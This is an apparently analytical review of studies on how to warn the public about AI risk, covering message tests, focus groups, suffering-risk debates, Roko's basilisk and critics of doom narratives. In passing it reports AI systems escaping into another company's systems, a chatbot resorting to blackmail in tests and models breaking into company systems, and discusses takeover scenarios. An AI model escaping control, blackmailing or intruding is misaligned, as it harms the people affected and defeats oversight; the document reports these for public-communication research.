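Messages about jobs scored best, followed by messages about children, which had the most consistent scores. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle. People more often picked messages on the other three themes as weakest, and existential risk had the lowest average score. It ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but adults aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six.

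Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that messages about existential risk are ineffective with the general public. Their method can't show this, because best-worst scores are relative. Every question produces a best and a worst message, so one theme has to come last even if all six are persuasive. Suppose 5% of people would sign a petition without seeing any message, 30% after one about jobs, 28% after one about children and 25% after one about extinction. The extinction message could come last in a best-worst test even though it made people five times as likely to sign. People would also prefer some messages to others even if none of them changed anyone's behaviour.

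A theme's average also depends on the particular messages chosen. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," scored badly enough to lower the whole theme's average. Without it, the average was about zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as strongest about as often as weakest. Three messages are also a small sample for a subject as broad as existential risk, which could include anything from a virus to a comfortable life under machines.

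People in this test also didn't sign or send anything; they were guessing what would move them. In the researchers' focus groups, people who cared a lot about jobs rarely connected the threat to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. So the theme with the best score might lead more people to take classes than to write to Congress. Still, a campaign that can run only one advertisement has some reason to prefer jobs or children, since the ranking was similar across most groups.

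### Why extinction might do badly

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the low score. The first comes from terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of their own death defend themselves against the anxiety. They may avoid the subject, dismiss the message or cling more firmly to what they already believe. A title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* might therefore catch people's attention but also make them reject the argument.

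The other results don't fit this explanation well. Weapons of mass destruction also kill people, yet messages about them scored higher. When the focus groups discussed children, participants repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that Google searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply in August 2025, when newspapers covered Raine's death, while searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low. People evidently don't avoid every story about AI and death. They might avoid thinking about their own death more than someone else's, though the death of a child is hardly a comfortable subject for parents.

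The second explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. If an AI system's abilities doubled every six months, they would be 1,024 times as great after five years. Someone who expected the first six months' gain to repeat every six months would predict only 11 times. This could make a warning that superintelligence is near sound absurd. But it explains only disbelief about the timing, since a person can think extinction is a long way off and still consider it worth preventing.

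The third explanation is that people engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives. This fits the ranking better than the other two. Jobs and children are part of most people's lives, while no one has been through an AI takeover. Few Americans have experienced an attack with weapons of mass destruction, but they have seen pictures of Hiroshima. The explanation doesn't account for inequality and mental health, which are also familiar but scored poorly.

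Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they took all three explanations from research on other subjects and that nobody has tested them directly on warnings about AI. People who reject such warnings sometimes give a simpler reason. In an earlier survey, 59% of people had agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 26% had disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined those who disagreed. Their most common reason, which 36% of them mentioned, was that other problems were more important, and many named climate change. Someone avoiding thoughts of death might use this as an excuse, but anyone who thinks AI is unlikely to kill people could sensibly say the same, so the answer can be explained without a special theory.

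### Making a distant risk feel personal

If a lack of personal connection is the main obstacle, a message that supplies one should persuade people. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The As-If Machine*, on two subjects other than AI risk. They built a program that asks users about their lives, then writes the opening of a story in which a policy failure affects them. The user continues the story, and the program suggests the next few words whenever the user pauses.

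In the first experiment, with 1,007 Americans, the story was about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut funding for training. In the second, with 894 people, it was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday life. Other participants either read an expert's story on the same subject or used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

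Writing the personal story made the problem feel closer in both experiments, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers typically vary) compared with reading the expert's story. It also raised support for protecting satellites by 0.54 standard deviations, which puts the average writer above about 71% of the people who read the expert's story. But it raised support for science funding by only 0.16, which puts the average writer above about 56%. Compared with unrelated writing, the effect on science funding was too small to distinguish from zero.

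So a problem can come to feel personal without much change in what people want done about it. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject is less politically divisive. They also replaced two policy questions with seven that were more sensitive, which may account for some of the difference. In the first experiment, the story changed policy views only among people who knew little about science funding.

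*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports a randomized experiment in which American parents read personalized letters about climate change, written by AI as though from the future. The letters stirred the parents' emotions but didn't make them more willing to act. Together, the two papers suggest that Trippenbach and colleagues' third explanation is incomplete, even if it's the best of the three.

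Nobody seems to have tested personal stories about AI catastrophe. Extinction would be an awkward subject because the narrator's death would soon end the story. A story about losing autonomy could continue, following the narrator as she applies for a job, appeals against a decision or votes in an election, and finds each time that no human had any say in the result. If closeness does help, disempowerment would have an advantage over extinction, at least in stories.

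### Company heads and a real incident

Engagious ran dial tests with conservative and liberal men and women in two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026. Participants turned a dial up or down as they listened to a script, to show which passages they liked. The script began with present problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, went on to catastrophic risks and ended with proposals for regulation.

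In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. By August, the escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems had become public, and Engagious used that story instead. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Risks that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

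This is good evidence that the new script worked better, but weaker evidence about why. The August script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, which prompted people to mention *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* and may have made sceptics more receptive. Engagious describes the effect as sizable but doesn't give scores or the number of participants. Focus groups are usually small, and people in them hear each other's reactions, so one horrified person can influence the rest of the group.

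Another change concerned autonomy. In July, the claim that AI was "making people dumber" had not impressed participants, because those who used AI didn't think it was happening to them. Engagious replaced this with the claim that AI is "dehumanizing", which scored much better, slightly more so among liberals. The new wording describes something being done to listeners instead of insulting them. It also has a different meaning, since someone can feel dehumanized by a company's hiring software without having lost any ability to think.

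People in the July round supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so their support can't show that they believed the warning. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some of the men feared that nothing would bind China if the United States restrained itself, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

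Expert warnings also did badly in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, which describes a series of informal polls. About 570 people estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven arguments and estimated the chance again. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. The argument from expert opinion had the worst result of the eleven.

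One reader suggested a good explanation for this. The argument was that experts put substantial credence, for example 5%, on human extinction, but participants' own estimates had started at a mean of 24% and a median of 11%. Someone who starts at 11% and learns that experts say 5% has a reason to lower their estimate. On this explanation, participants may have trusted the experts. Campaigners should therefore check whether their audience's estimate is already higher before quoting an expert's.

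The polls also give some reason to doubt that people's estimates mean much. One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. The only reason it gave to fear advanced AI was that AI might contribute a lot to music production, but participants rated it the third most compelling. When an early version of the poll listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 didn't change them. Most of the other message tests leave out the counterarguments that a campaign would face in public.

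*AI X-risk in the News*, which describes older tests of media coverage, suggests that reputable outlets may be more persuasive. It reports that concern rose by more than 2.5 points on a ten-point scale after people saw an item from the Economist, far more than the 0.31 points in Hoes and Gilardi's experiment. But the older tests asked people the same question before and after the item, so participants could easily guess what the researcher hoped to see. Hoes and Gilardi partly avoided this problem by comparing separate groups.

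### Newcomers and experts

The audience at the Harvard event in March 2026 also answered the same questions twice. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, organized the survey around a talk on the book. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

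Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, but the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. People chose from seven bands, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each. The median is the midpoint of the band chosen by the 45th of the 89 people, ranked by estimate, so a few people near the middle can move it by 20 points by changing bands. Of the 89, 54 chose the same band both times, 29 moved up and six moved down. The question also told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so a person who expected regulation could give a high answer and still be less pessimistic about the real future.

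Newcomers changed most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs, for an average rise of 12 points. People who had heard a great deal rose by three points on average. None of the ten self-described experts went up, and two went down. (Two people are too few to suggest that experts in general would become less worried.)

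*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) similarly reports little change among AI experts who read articles on AI safety. They became very slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to rule out chance. The simplest explanation is that they had already heard the arguments and taken them into account.

The newcomers may have understood a strong argument for the first time, or they may have deferred to a confident speaker in front of an audience that mostly agreed with him. They had also chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title. Organizers could separate these explanations by randomly inviting people to hear either Soares or an equally confident sceptic. If newcomers shifted their views about as far towards the sceptic's, the original result would mainly show that they were easy to persuade.

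### Human-like words

Critics of AI coverage often object to phrases that make machines sound like people, partly because such phrases might encourage unrealistic fears. Hou and colleagues tested this in the main part of their 2026 study. Of the 815 Americans whose answers they kept, 718 read a packet of seven or eight pages about either chatbots or recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to watch or buy. Half the packets used human-like language. In the human-like version of one chatbot passage, nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the plainer version refers only to "the mechanisms behind them".

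Human-like wording made little or no difference. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect on 12 of the 13 measures, including the fear of losing control, and was inconclusive on the other. But a German experiment with 862 people found that machine-like wording increased trust in AI, so some judgements may be more sensitive than others. Reading human-like language for years might also affect people differently from reading eight pages of it.

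The two versions of each packet gave much the same facts in different words. The Doomsday packet gave its readers different facts from the other packets, and their views changed. But Hou and colleagues had only 97 readers for that packet and didn't compare different kinds of catastrophe.

### Comparing the outcomes directly

No published experiment seems to compare extinction, vast suffering and permanent disempowerment under the same conditions. The closest is a pilot study by Wilson, who advocates a mass movement for AI safety. He gave each of 100 people one of four short texts: a list of experts' warnings, an explanation of how AI can take its goals too literally, an analogy for superintelligence, or a story about gradual loss of control. The story did best, scoring 1.88 on his scale for increased concern and 2.04 for increased support for regulation. The explanation of literal goals did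 worst, scoring 1.24 and 1.60.

These differences could easily be due to chance, as Wilson says. Each text had only about 25 readers, and 20 of the 100 participants were his friends and relatives. If the texts really differ as much as his scores suggest, he would have needed a little over 200 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. He also asked people how much the text had changed their minds, which encourages polite answers. Only the text about losing control was a story, so its advantage might come from its form rather than its subject.

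The AI Impacts polls also provide weak evidence for this. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, such as people building catastrophic tools or changing things too fast, raised readers' estimates of the risk more than arguments about machines as a rival species. Only about 45 people read each argument in the main poll, and the question combined extinction with disempowerment.

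FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends telling the public that a few companies and institutions control AI and use it to stay powerful, and says this increases support for regulation. An experiment on disempowerment would have to separate this message from warnings about humanity as a whole losing control. Otherwise, a text about humanity losing its future might persuade readers because they dislike technology companies.

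A direct comparison would give each person one of several texts at random. All the texts would open the same way, for example with scientists warning that companies could lose control of a very capable AI within 20 years, and would differ only in what they say happens next.

| Text | What happens after the shared opening |
|---|---|
| Extinction | The AI kills everyone |
| Disempowerment | People live in comfort but can never again decide anything important |
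| Human suffering | The AI keeps people alive in misery, with no way out |
| Digital suffering | The AI creates vast numbers of digital minds that suffer |
| Present harms | No shared opening; AI costs people jobs and harms children |
| Control | No warning; a description of how chatbots work |

An experiment needs two texts about suffering, one about AI systems and one about people, because it matters who suffers. People in the Clearer Thinking survey worried little about AI systems that might suffer, but they might feel very differently about their own grandchildren suffering.

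The texts should match in length, source and vividness, and each outcome needs several versions, so that one clumsy sentence can't make the whole outcome look unpersuasive, as the therapist message did for mental health. Half the readers of each catastrophe text should also see the same stated probability, perhaps 10%, and the other half no number. If extinction did worse than disempowerment only without the number, the likely reason would be that people find it less believable. If it did equally badly with the number, people might believe it and still not want to hear about it.

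Afterwards, the researchers should ask how likely and how bad people think the outcome is, because a text can change one judgment without changing the other. They should also ask about a policy with a real drawback, such as a longer wait for new medicines, and have people rank AI among other issues. Then they could offer people a chance to act, such as by sending a message to a representative or donating part of their payment for taking part. They should ask the questions again a month later. To learn which text attracts readers, they would need a separate test in which people could scroll past it, because survey panel members are paid to read the text.

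Such a study would need about 1,570 readers per text, or around 9,400 for all six, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two texts. That is slightly fewer people than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Measuring differences in behaviour would take more readers. If 10% of people wrote to their representative after one text and 12% after another, detecting that difference would take about 3,800 readers per text, plus extra to allow for people who don't come back after a month.

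## Whether to warn the public about suffering

Public warnings about AI rarely mention suffering on a vast scale. *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that the prospect of such suffering would move powerful people more than extinction does. The author accepts that suffering on this scale is less likely than extinction. People now routinely ask company heads for their P(doom), and the author wants them to ask for "P(suffering)" as well.

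The author uses "suffering risks" to mean large numbers of humans in intense, lasting pain, which is narrower than researchers' use of the term. This meaning suits a campaign better because respondents to the Clearer Thinking survey worried little about AI systems that might suffer.

### Would leaders listen?

The author thinks leaders have heard so many predictions of death, from nuclear war to climate change, that another makes no difference. But politicians and company heads reacted within days when Hubinger warned in September 2026 that everyone could die, which counts against this view.

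The author also expects pain to hold attention better than death because it is concrete, and cites the lasting popularity of Dante's *Inferno*. But *The Terminator* has probably reached more people than Ellison's story of torture, and readers can enjoy a frightening poem without changing how they run a company. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, which advises people who already work on the problem, describes preventing such suffering as an abstract, emotionally distant goal that nobody can finish. A slightly smaller chance of pain for strangers in the far future isn't concrete in the way a burnt hand is.

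*AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* compares the danger to factory farming, in which a system designed for efficiency makes animals suffer although nobody wishes them harm. The comparison illustrates well how an indifferent AI might treat people, but it is poor evidence that suffering moves leaders to act, because they have known about factory farming for decades and mostly left it alone.

The historical argument for warning people about suffering is that fear of hell once led medieval nobles to pay for cathedrals and monasteries and to go on crusade. Those nobles lived among people who believed in hell, and the Church offered each of them a remedy that didn't depend on what his neighbours did. A company head who stops racing gets little protection if his rivals carry on. Penance also didn't require much restraint. William the Conqueror founded Battle Abbey to atone for the bloodshed of his conquest,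 but he kept England. An executive today might similarly pay for a safety institute and continue to race. The crusades are also a poor example to cite in favour of fear, since frightened people did great harm in them because they were told it would save them.

The argument from self-interest is stronger. An elderly executive who expects to die in ten years may see AI as his only chance of living far longer, and if it kills him, he loses only those ten years. If he values the ten years at 10 and a very long life at 100, and racing ahead gives him a 30% chance of the long life and a 70% chance of immediate death, then racing is worth 30 on average, against 10 for holding back. If one percentage point of the deaths became lasting misery with a value of −*x*, racing would be worth 30 − 0.01*x*, which is less than 10 when *x* exceeds 2,000. Holding back would then be better for him if he thought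 the misery was more than 20 times as bad as the long life is good, as someone who dreads torment might well think.

But he would have to believe the chance is 1%. If he put it at 0.01%, *x* would have to exceed 200,000. The author thinks leaders see lethal technology as a contest they might win, but would see a machine able to torment their children as more of a trap. However, both dangers arise mainly because the AI escapes its owner's control, so a leader who is sure his AI will obey him can dismiss them.

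### A rule that regulators could check

The author proposes a rule, "never build AI systems that can cause sustained human suffering", alongside the bans on torture, biological weapons and the first use of nuclear weapons. First use isn't subject to an established ban, since most nuclear-armed states, including the United States and Russia, haven't promised to refrain from it. A bigger problem is that the word "can" would make the rule forbid almost every powerful AI, because any system capable of running a hospital or a power grid could cause sustained suffering.

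A narrower version is more practical. Developers would have to build systems that people can stop and correct, and regulators would treat threats or emotional manipulation by an AI as a failure in itself, without first settling how likely extinction is. Inspectors could look for such behavior now, as Anthropic did when it found that a chatbot might resort to blackmail. Finding none would be weak evidence about how a much more capable system would behave. The proposal is still useful, and a government could adopt it without a public campaign about suffering, simply because nobody wants a product that threatens its customers.

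The post gives another reason to consider suffering when writing rules. Legislators who thought only about extinction might write a rule that a machine could satisfy while making people miserable, because "keep humans alive" is an easier instruction to satisfy than "make sure humans flourish".

### What readers replied

One reader doubted that warnings fail because "you and all your children and grandchildren might die" doesn't sound bad enough. People who shrug at that sentence presumably don't believe it, and they would find a worse but less likely outcome harder to believe. The campaign group PauseAI already warns volunteers in its *Communication Strategy* that people's gut response to extinction is to dismiss it as crazy talk.

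The same reader objected that suffering risks are more speculative than extinction, and that comparisons with hell would make them easy to dismiss as religious prophecy in scientific language. The author replied that campaigners need to reach the Trump administration, and that a connection with religion might help. This is possible, but believers already have an account, unrelated to AI, of who goes to hell and why.

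The author also recalled that when Sam Altman told the Senate AI might kill everyone, people thought he meant job losses. The word "suffering" could be misread in the same way, because it covers unemployment and anxiety as well as torment. Another reader remarked that complaints about AI's water use do well because anyone can measure the water and it is disappearing now. Vast future suffering can't be measured that way and isn't happening yet.

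### Roko's basilisk

The best-known public discussion of suffering caused by AI began with an argument that LessWrong tried to suppress. In July 2010 a user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence, even one built to serve human values, might punish people who had known about existential risks and hadn't given all their spare money to reducing them. Fear of punishment would push people to help bring the machine about sooner. The threat could influence only those who had thought about it, so reading the argument supposedly put the reader in danger. People named it after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance. According to LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk*, Roko meant the argument as a reason never to build such an AI.

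Other users pointed out an obvious flaw in the argument at the time. Once the machine existed, punishing people would use resources and couldn't change what they had already done. Some decision theories allow an agent to keep a promise or carry out a threat in such a case, but the parties would need detailed knowledge of each other, which no human has of a future AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. Roko had mentioned that the idea had given someone at Yudkowsky's institute terrible nightmares, and Yudkowsky said he didn't want it to do the same to others. He also said that people who imagined a blackmailer in enough detail might give it a motive to carry out the blackmail. He later explained that he had never believed Roko's version of the idea, but had feared that somebody might fix its flaws and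 saw no benefit to readers that would justify the risk.

The ban made the idea famous. Other websites spread it as forbidden knowledge, and RationalWiki, a site that criticizes fringe beliefs, inferred that LessWrong's users accepted it. While the ban lasted, the users could hardly correct this on their own forum. In 2014 the magazine Slate called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* describes its later role in their relationship. IFLScience's *Roko’s Basilisk* reports that Roko came to regret the post.

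In *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a blogger still uses the episode to discredit Yudkowsky as an author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An argument he rejected has become a way to dismiss his warning about extinction. LessWrong's account relates this to "weirdness points", the idea that people will tolerate only so many strange opinions from one speaker. It also gives the opposing view, that strangeness can attract an audience open to new ideas.

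*AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* treats the basilisk's fame as evidence that machine-inflicted suffering fascinates people, but the ban on discussing it explains that fame at least as well. Musk is the one powerful man whose interest in the basilisk is well known, and he still went on to found another AI company. He presumably never believed the threat, and a public campaign would face the same disbelief.

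The episode suggests that a visible ban draws attention to an idea and silences the people best placed to explain why it is wrong. Staying silent may have worked in other cases, since nobody hears about the ideas that people quietly dropped.

### Why specialists prefer to speak quietly

Nine years later, people who work on suffering risks tried persuasion instead of a ban. The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) was part of a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and its research institute later became the Center on Long-Term Risk. In *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)*, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) advise writers to discuss practical ways to prevent vast suffering without dwelling on how bad the future could be. They recommend vivid descriptions only where the main point depends on them, because such descriptions can provoke rash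 decisions and make an outcome seem likelier than it is. If cooperation conflicts with honesty, they tell writers to choose honesty.

Vollmer and colleagues mainly feared violence. A person who expects the future to contain more bad than good, trusts their own calculations over everyone else's judgement and acts on ideas literally might decide to help bring about extinction. They condemn any such attempt, and think it would probably fail or increase suffering. Warnings of extinction don't make extinction look like an escape from suffering, though they can also be linked to violence, as in the 2026 attack on Altman's home that *On AI Doom* describes.

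Vollmer and colleagues also worried about reputation. If outsiders came to associate concern about suffering with a wish to end the world, AI safety researchers might refuse to work with the field, and donors and recruits would stay away.

Another reason for care is that warnings about suffering can distress readers. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Facing Up to the Worst* sets out a six-week course that promises a supportive environment for a disturbing subject, welcomes sceptics and directs participants towards practical action. An advertisement or a viral post can't provide that support. Even *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* includes a plea to readers not to end their lives over the futures it describes.

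Specialists have mostly addressed small audiences. In *New book on s-risks*, Baumann says that he wrote *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) mainly for effective altruists who already care about the far future, and that he focused on realistic, avoidable risks. But his description of the book opens with *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Black Mirror*, so he evidently saw some use in frightening stories.

The remaining worry is that warnings could help someone who wants to make threats. In its plans for 2020, the Effective Altruism Foundation said that threats by powerful AIs, or by people using them, might be among the largest sources of expected suffering. *What are information hazards?* explains Bostrom's more general point that publicizing a danger can show an adversary where to look. A campaign built on leaders' fears for their children would show adversaries what to threaten those leaders with. *AI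 Doomers Should Raise Hell* expresses hope that public condemnation of cruelty will enter AI training data and improve future systems, but also a suspicion that AI could learn from such data that threats work. A campaign would supply both lessons, but either may add little, because human writing already contains thousands of years of threats and objections to them.

In a companion document, *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, Beckstead (2019) advises groups focused on extinction to compromise with the suffering specialists by acknowledging that humanity might survive into a future containing great suffering. He suggests discussing ways to reduce that suffering mainly with audiences likely to be receptive. MIRI, Bostrom and Ord endorsed this advice.

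Beckstead worked for Open Philanthropy, a large funder that gave the Foundation $1 million over two years. Each year's share was equivalent to about half of the Foundation's planned budget for 2020. Knutsson (2019), a critic of the guidelines, asked whether the grant was conditional on what the Foundation said about the future. The Foundation's co-director declined to answer. The Foundation wrote that it expected the guidelines to increase funders' interest, and mentioned this grant. This shows that protecting the field's reputation was partly a way of protecting its income. It doesn't prove that anyone stayed silent in exchange for money, and it doesn't affect the arguments about violence and distress. The Foundation later admitted that it should have sought more feedback and published the guidelines sooner.

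### The complaint of complacency

Others think the field has been far too quiet. *Why are we so complacent about AI hell* argues that suffering risks are more important, more neglected and easier to reduce than the risk that AI pursues the wrong aims. The author would accept one second of extreme suffering only in exchange for ten years of extreme bliss, a ratio of about 1 to 300 million, and guesses that the chance of a suffering catastrophe is between 0.1% and 10%. Both figures are rough, and the author admits that the ratio varies greatly between imagined cases. The claim of neglect is easier to support, since 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, lists only two key organisations working on the problem.

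The claim that the problem is easier rests on a comparison with a shooting range, where missing the bystanders is easier than hitting the centre of the target. The author thinks the main task is to prevent destructive conflict between AIs, and that any reasonably rational AI would adopt a method of avoiding it. But if every AI gains from peace, capable AIs might find one without human help. If some AIs gain from conflict, the task is harder than the comparison suggests.

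One reader replied that they avoided the subject because their painful history made it frightening, and they suspected that some researchers did the same. Fear may therefore explain some of the apparent complacency, and more vivid warnings could drive such people further away. Another reader thought complacency was normal for any danger that doesn't immediately affect people's own lives, and advised the author to recommend a specific action.

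Even if the complaint is right about the size of the danger, it supports more research, as its author asks. Public warnings need a separate argument, because a worse outcome magnifies both the good and the harm a warning might do. Suppose a campaign has a 10% chance of lowering the probability of vast suffering by one in ten thousand, and a 5% chance of raising it by three in ten thousand, perhaps by teaching someone which threats work. On average, the campaign raises the probability by 0.05 in ten thousand (0.05 × 3 − 0.10 × 1). If the outcome were a thousand times worse, the expected harm would be a thousand times greater. If the chance of backfiring were 2% instead, the campaign would lower the probability on average, and the severity of the outcome would be a strong reason to run it.

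Nobody has measured either chance. A private briefing for officials who are drafting safety rules would frighten fewer people than a public warning and reveal less to anyone who wanted to make threats. It could also keep those officials from writing a rule that protects people's survival but not their quality of life.

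## The dispute over dramatic warnings

Warnings of extinction also have critics. Some think the claim is false, because nobody has explained how AI would kill everyone or because earlier alarms about technology proved wrong. Others object to making it, saying that it draws on images from films, distracts from present harms, advertises AI companies' products, reduces the speaker's credibility, or drives people to despair or violence. Objections about a warning's effects can't show that it is false, but even a true warning can do more harm than good.

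The critics also disagree about AI itself. Morris (2026), in *VET*, sorts American media coverage by whether it presents AI as good or bad, as more or less capable, and as likely to improve and spread quickly or slowly. She finds four common narratives.

| Narrative | AI is | Capability | Progress | Morris's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Good | High | Fast | Sam Altman's essay "The Gentle Singularity" |
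| Doom | Bad | High | Fast | Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| Denial | Bad | Low | Slow | Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's *The AI Con* |
| Normalcy | Neutral to good | Moderate | Slow | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" |

Morris thinks all four positions exaggerate. She says hype leads people to trust AI too much, and denial means ignoring its successes in coding, medicine and mathematics. Normalcy could leave people unprepared, because AI has improved faster than earlier technologies did. She objects that doom makes people overestimate "extremely low-probability events", but she assumes the probability is extremely low without arguing for it. Her scheme also groups someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction with someone who sees a 99% chance. It is better suited to classifying statements than people, since Dario Amodei appears under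 hype for an optimistic essay and under doom for signing the 2023 statement on extinction.

The scheme shows that people can reject warnings of extinction for incompatible reasons. Those who hold the "denial" view think AI is too weak to kill everyone, while those who hold the "hype" view think it will be powerful and kind.

### Distraction from present harms

In June 2023, the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, written by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues soon after the 2023 statement, made the argument more fully. They argued that governments can pass only so many laws a year and that academics and funders can't take on every problem, so making extinction a global priority would draw attention away from surveillance, biased software and the effects of AI on workers.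 They wanted research on extinction to continue, but at a lower priority than those problems.

Richards and colleagues compared the case for putting extinction first to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell, however unlikely, would be infinitely bad. The wager depends on an infinite harm, which outweighs everything else at any probability above zero, but the case for concern about AI works with finite numbers. A one in a million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, and a 5% chance amounts to 400 million. Richards and colleagues also pointed out that society spends little on deflecting asteroids. Ord, however, puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at about one in a million from asteroids and comets and one in ten from AI. Whether extinction talk is a distraction therefore depends partly on whether the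 danger is real.

Richards and colleagues also asked why AI researchers, if they truly believed in the danger, didn't want to stop their research or have governments control it like nuclear weapons. That was a fair question in 2023, but it has less force now that more than half of the researchers in a 2026 survey favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced systems.

Dramatic warnings could distract individuals or institutions, and the evidence differs for each. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found no consistent distraction among individuals, and Morris, who raises the worry herself, cites their result as evidence against it.

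No comparable experiment exists for governments and funders, and the objection is more plausible for them, because a ministry has to divide its officials' time between dangers, while a person can worry about both at once. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or free speech. This narrowed the institute's work, but the government's stated reason was security and crime, so warnings of extinction may have had little to do with it. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers both kinds of danger, regulating hiring software as well as the most capable general models.

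The effect on funding is harder to assess. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. Work on biased software lost a great deal of money if those donors would otherwise have funded it, but none if they would have spent the money on other causes or on themselves.

Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that promotes fairness in AI, made a different complaint in 2026. She said the money behind the opposing camps had polarized the field, so policymakers saw AI safety as something to either embrace or resist, just when AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention. Such polarization could happen even if people had unlimited attention. A politician who sees every AI rule as the other side's project may also vote against a rule on hiring software.

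Some policies for reducing the risk of extinction conflict with efforts to reduce other harms from AI. Richards and colleagues gave the example of limits on publishing AI models, which might keep dangerous systems from spreading but would also make them harder for outsiders to inspect and might entrench monopolies. Other policies, such as keeping AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons, serve both aims. Legislators would still have to settle the conflicts case by case if people talked less about extinction.

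### Skynet and the tiger

Agar and Vilaça apply the idea of limited attention to films. They take the phrase "finite pool of worry" from the psychologist Elke Weber and the idea of charisma from the sociologist Max Weber, who used it for leaders who seem to have exceptional powers. Conservationists know that, among endangered animals, the public cares a great deal about the Siberian tiger and hardly at all about the sandy blind mole-rat. Agar and Vilaça compare Skynet to the tiger and climate change to the mole-rat.

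They distinguish changes in worry caused by new evidence from those caused by something else, such as a well-made film. They think ChatGPT's abilities gave people a reason to worry somewhat more about superintelligence, but that part of the increase came from *The Terminator*.

However, they acknowledge that they don't estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is, and without an estimate they can't show that people worry about it too much. They also accept that a climate film that offers no evidence could still raise worry to the right level, and the same could be true of a film about AI. Worry about AI also doesn't seem to have displaced worry about climate change. When Britons named likely causes of extinction in 2024, more than six times as many named climate change as named AI.

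Films can also make people dismiss a warning. A few Americans who disagreed with the 2023 statement told Rethink Priorities that people who feared AI had watched too much science fiction. Only 2.9% of those who disagreed mentioned science fiction, so it probably isn't a major reason for disbelief either.

A better version of the objection is that films teach people to fear the wrong thing. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, write that decades of science fiction have reinforced the habit of treating AI systems as near-human or superhuman minds. A viewer of *The Terminator* might watch for a machine that becomes conscious and starts to hate people. But an AI could kill people without being conscious or hating anyone, and people who hand an office's decisions over to AI one by one won't see anything that looks like Skynet, the AI in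 the film.

Agar and Vilaça's own reassurance has a similar weakness. They think it highly unlikely that a language model could learn America's nuclear launch codes, because the codes aren't on Reddit or Wikipedia. They may be right about launch codes, but an intruder can exploit a flaw in a system without knowing its password, and AI models have since broken into real companies' systems during tests.

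### Who gains from alarm

A warning that AI might end the world can also work as an advertisement, because a product that could do that must be very powerful. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball says the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. Gizmodo describes executives' early warnings as partly "a sales tactic" and notes that the same executives now tell everyone to calm down. Morris adds that doom stories may lead people to trust AI too much, because they present it as extremely capable.

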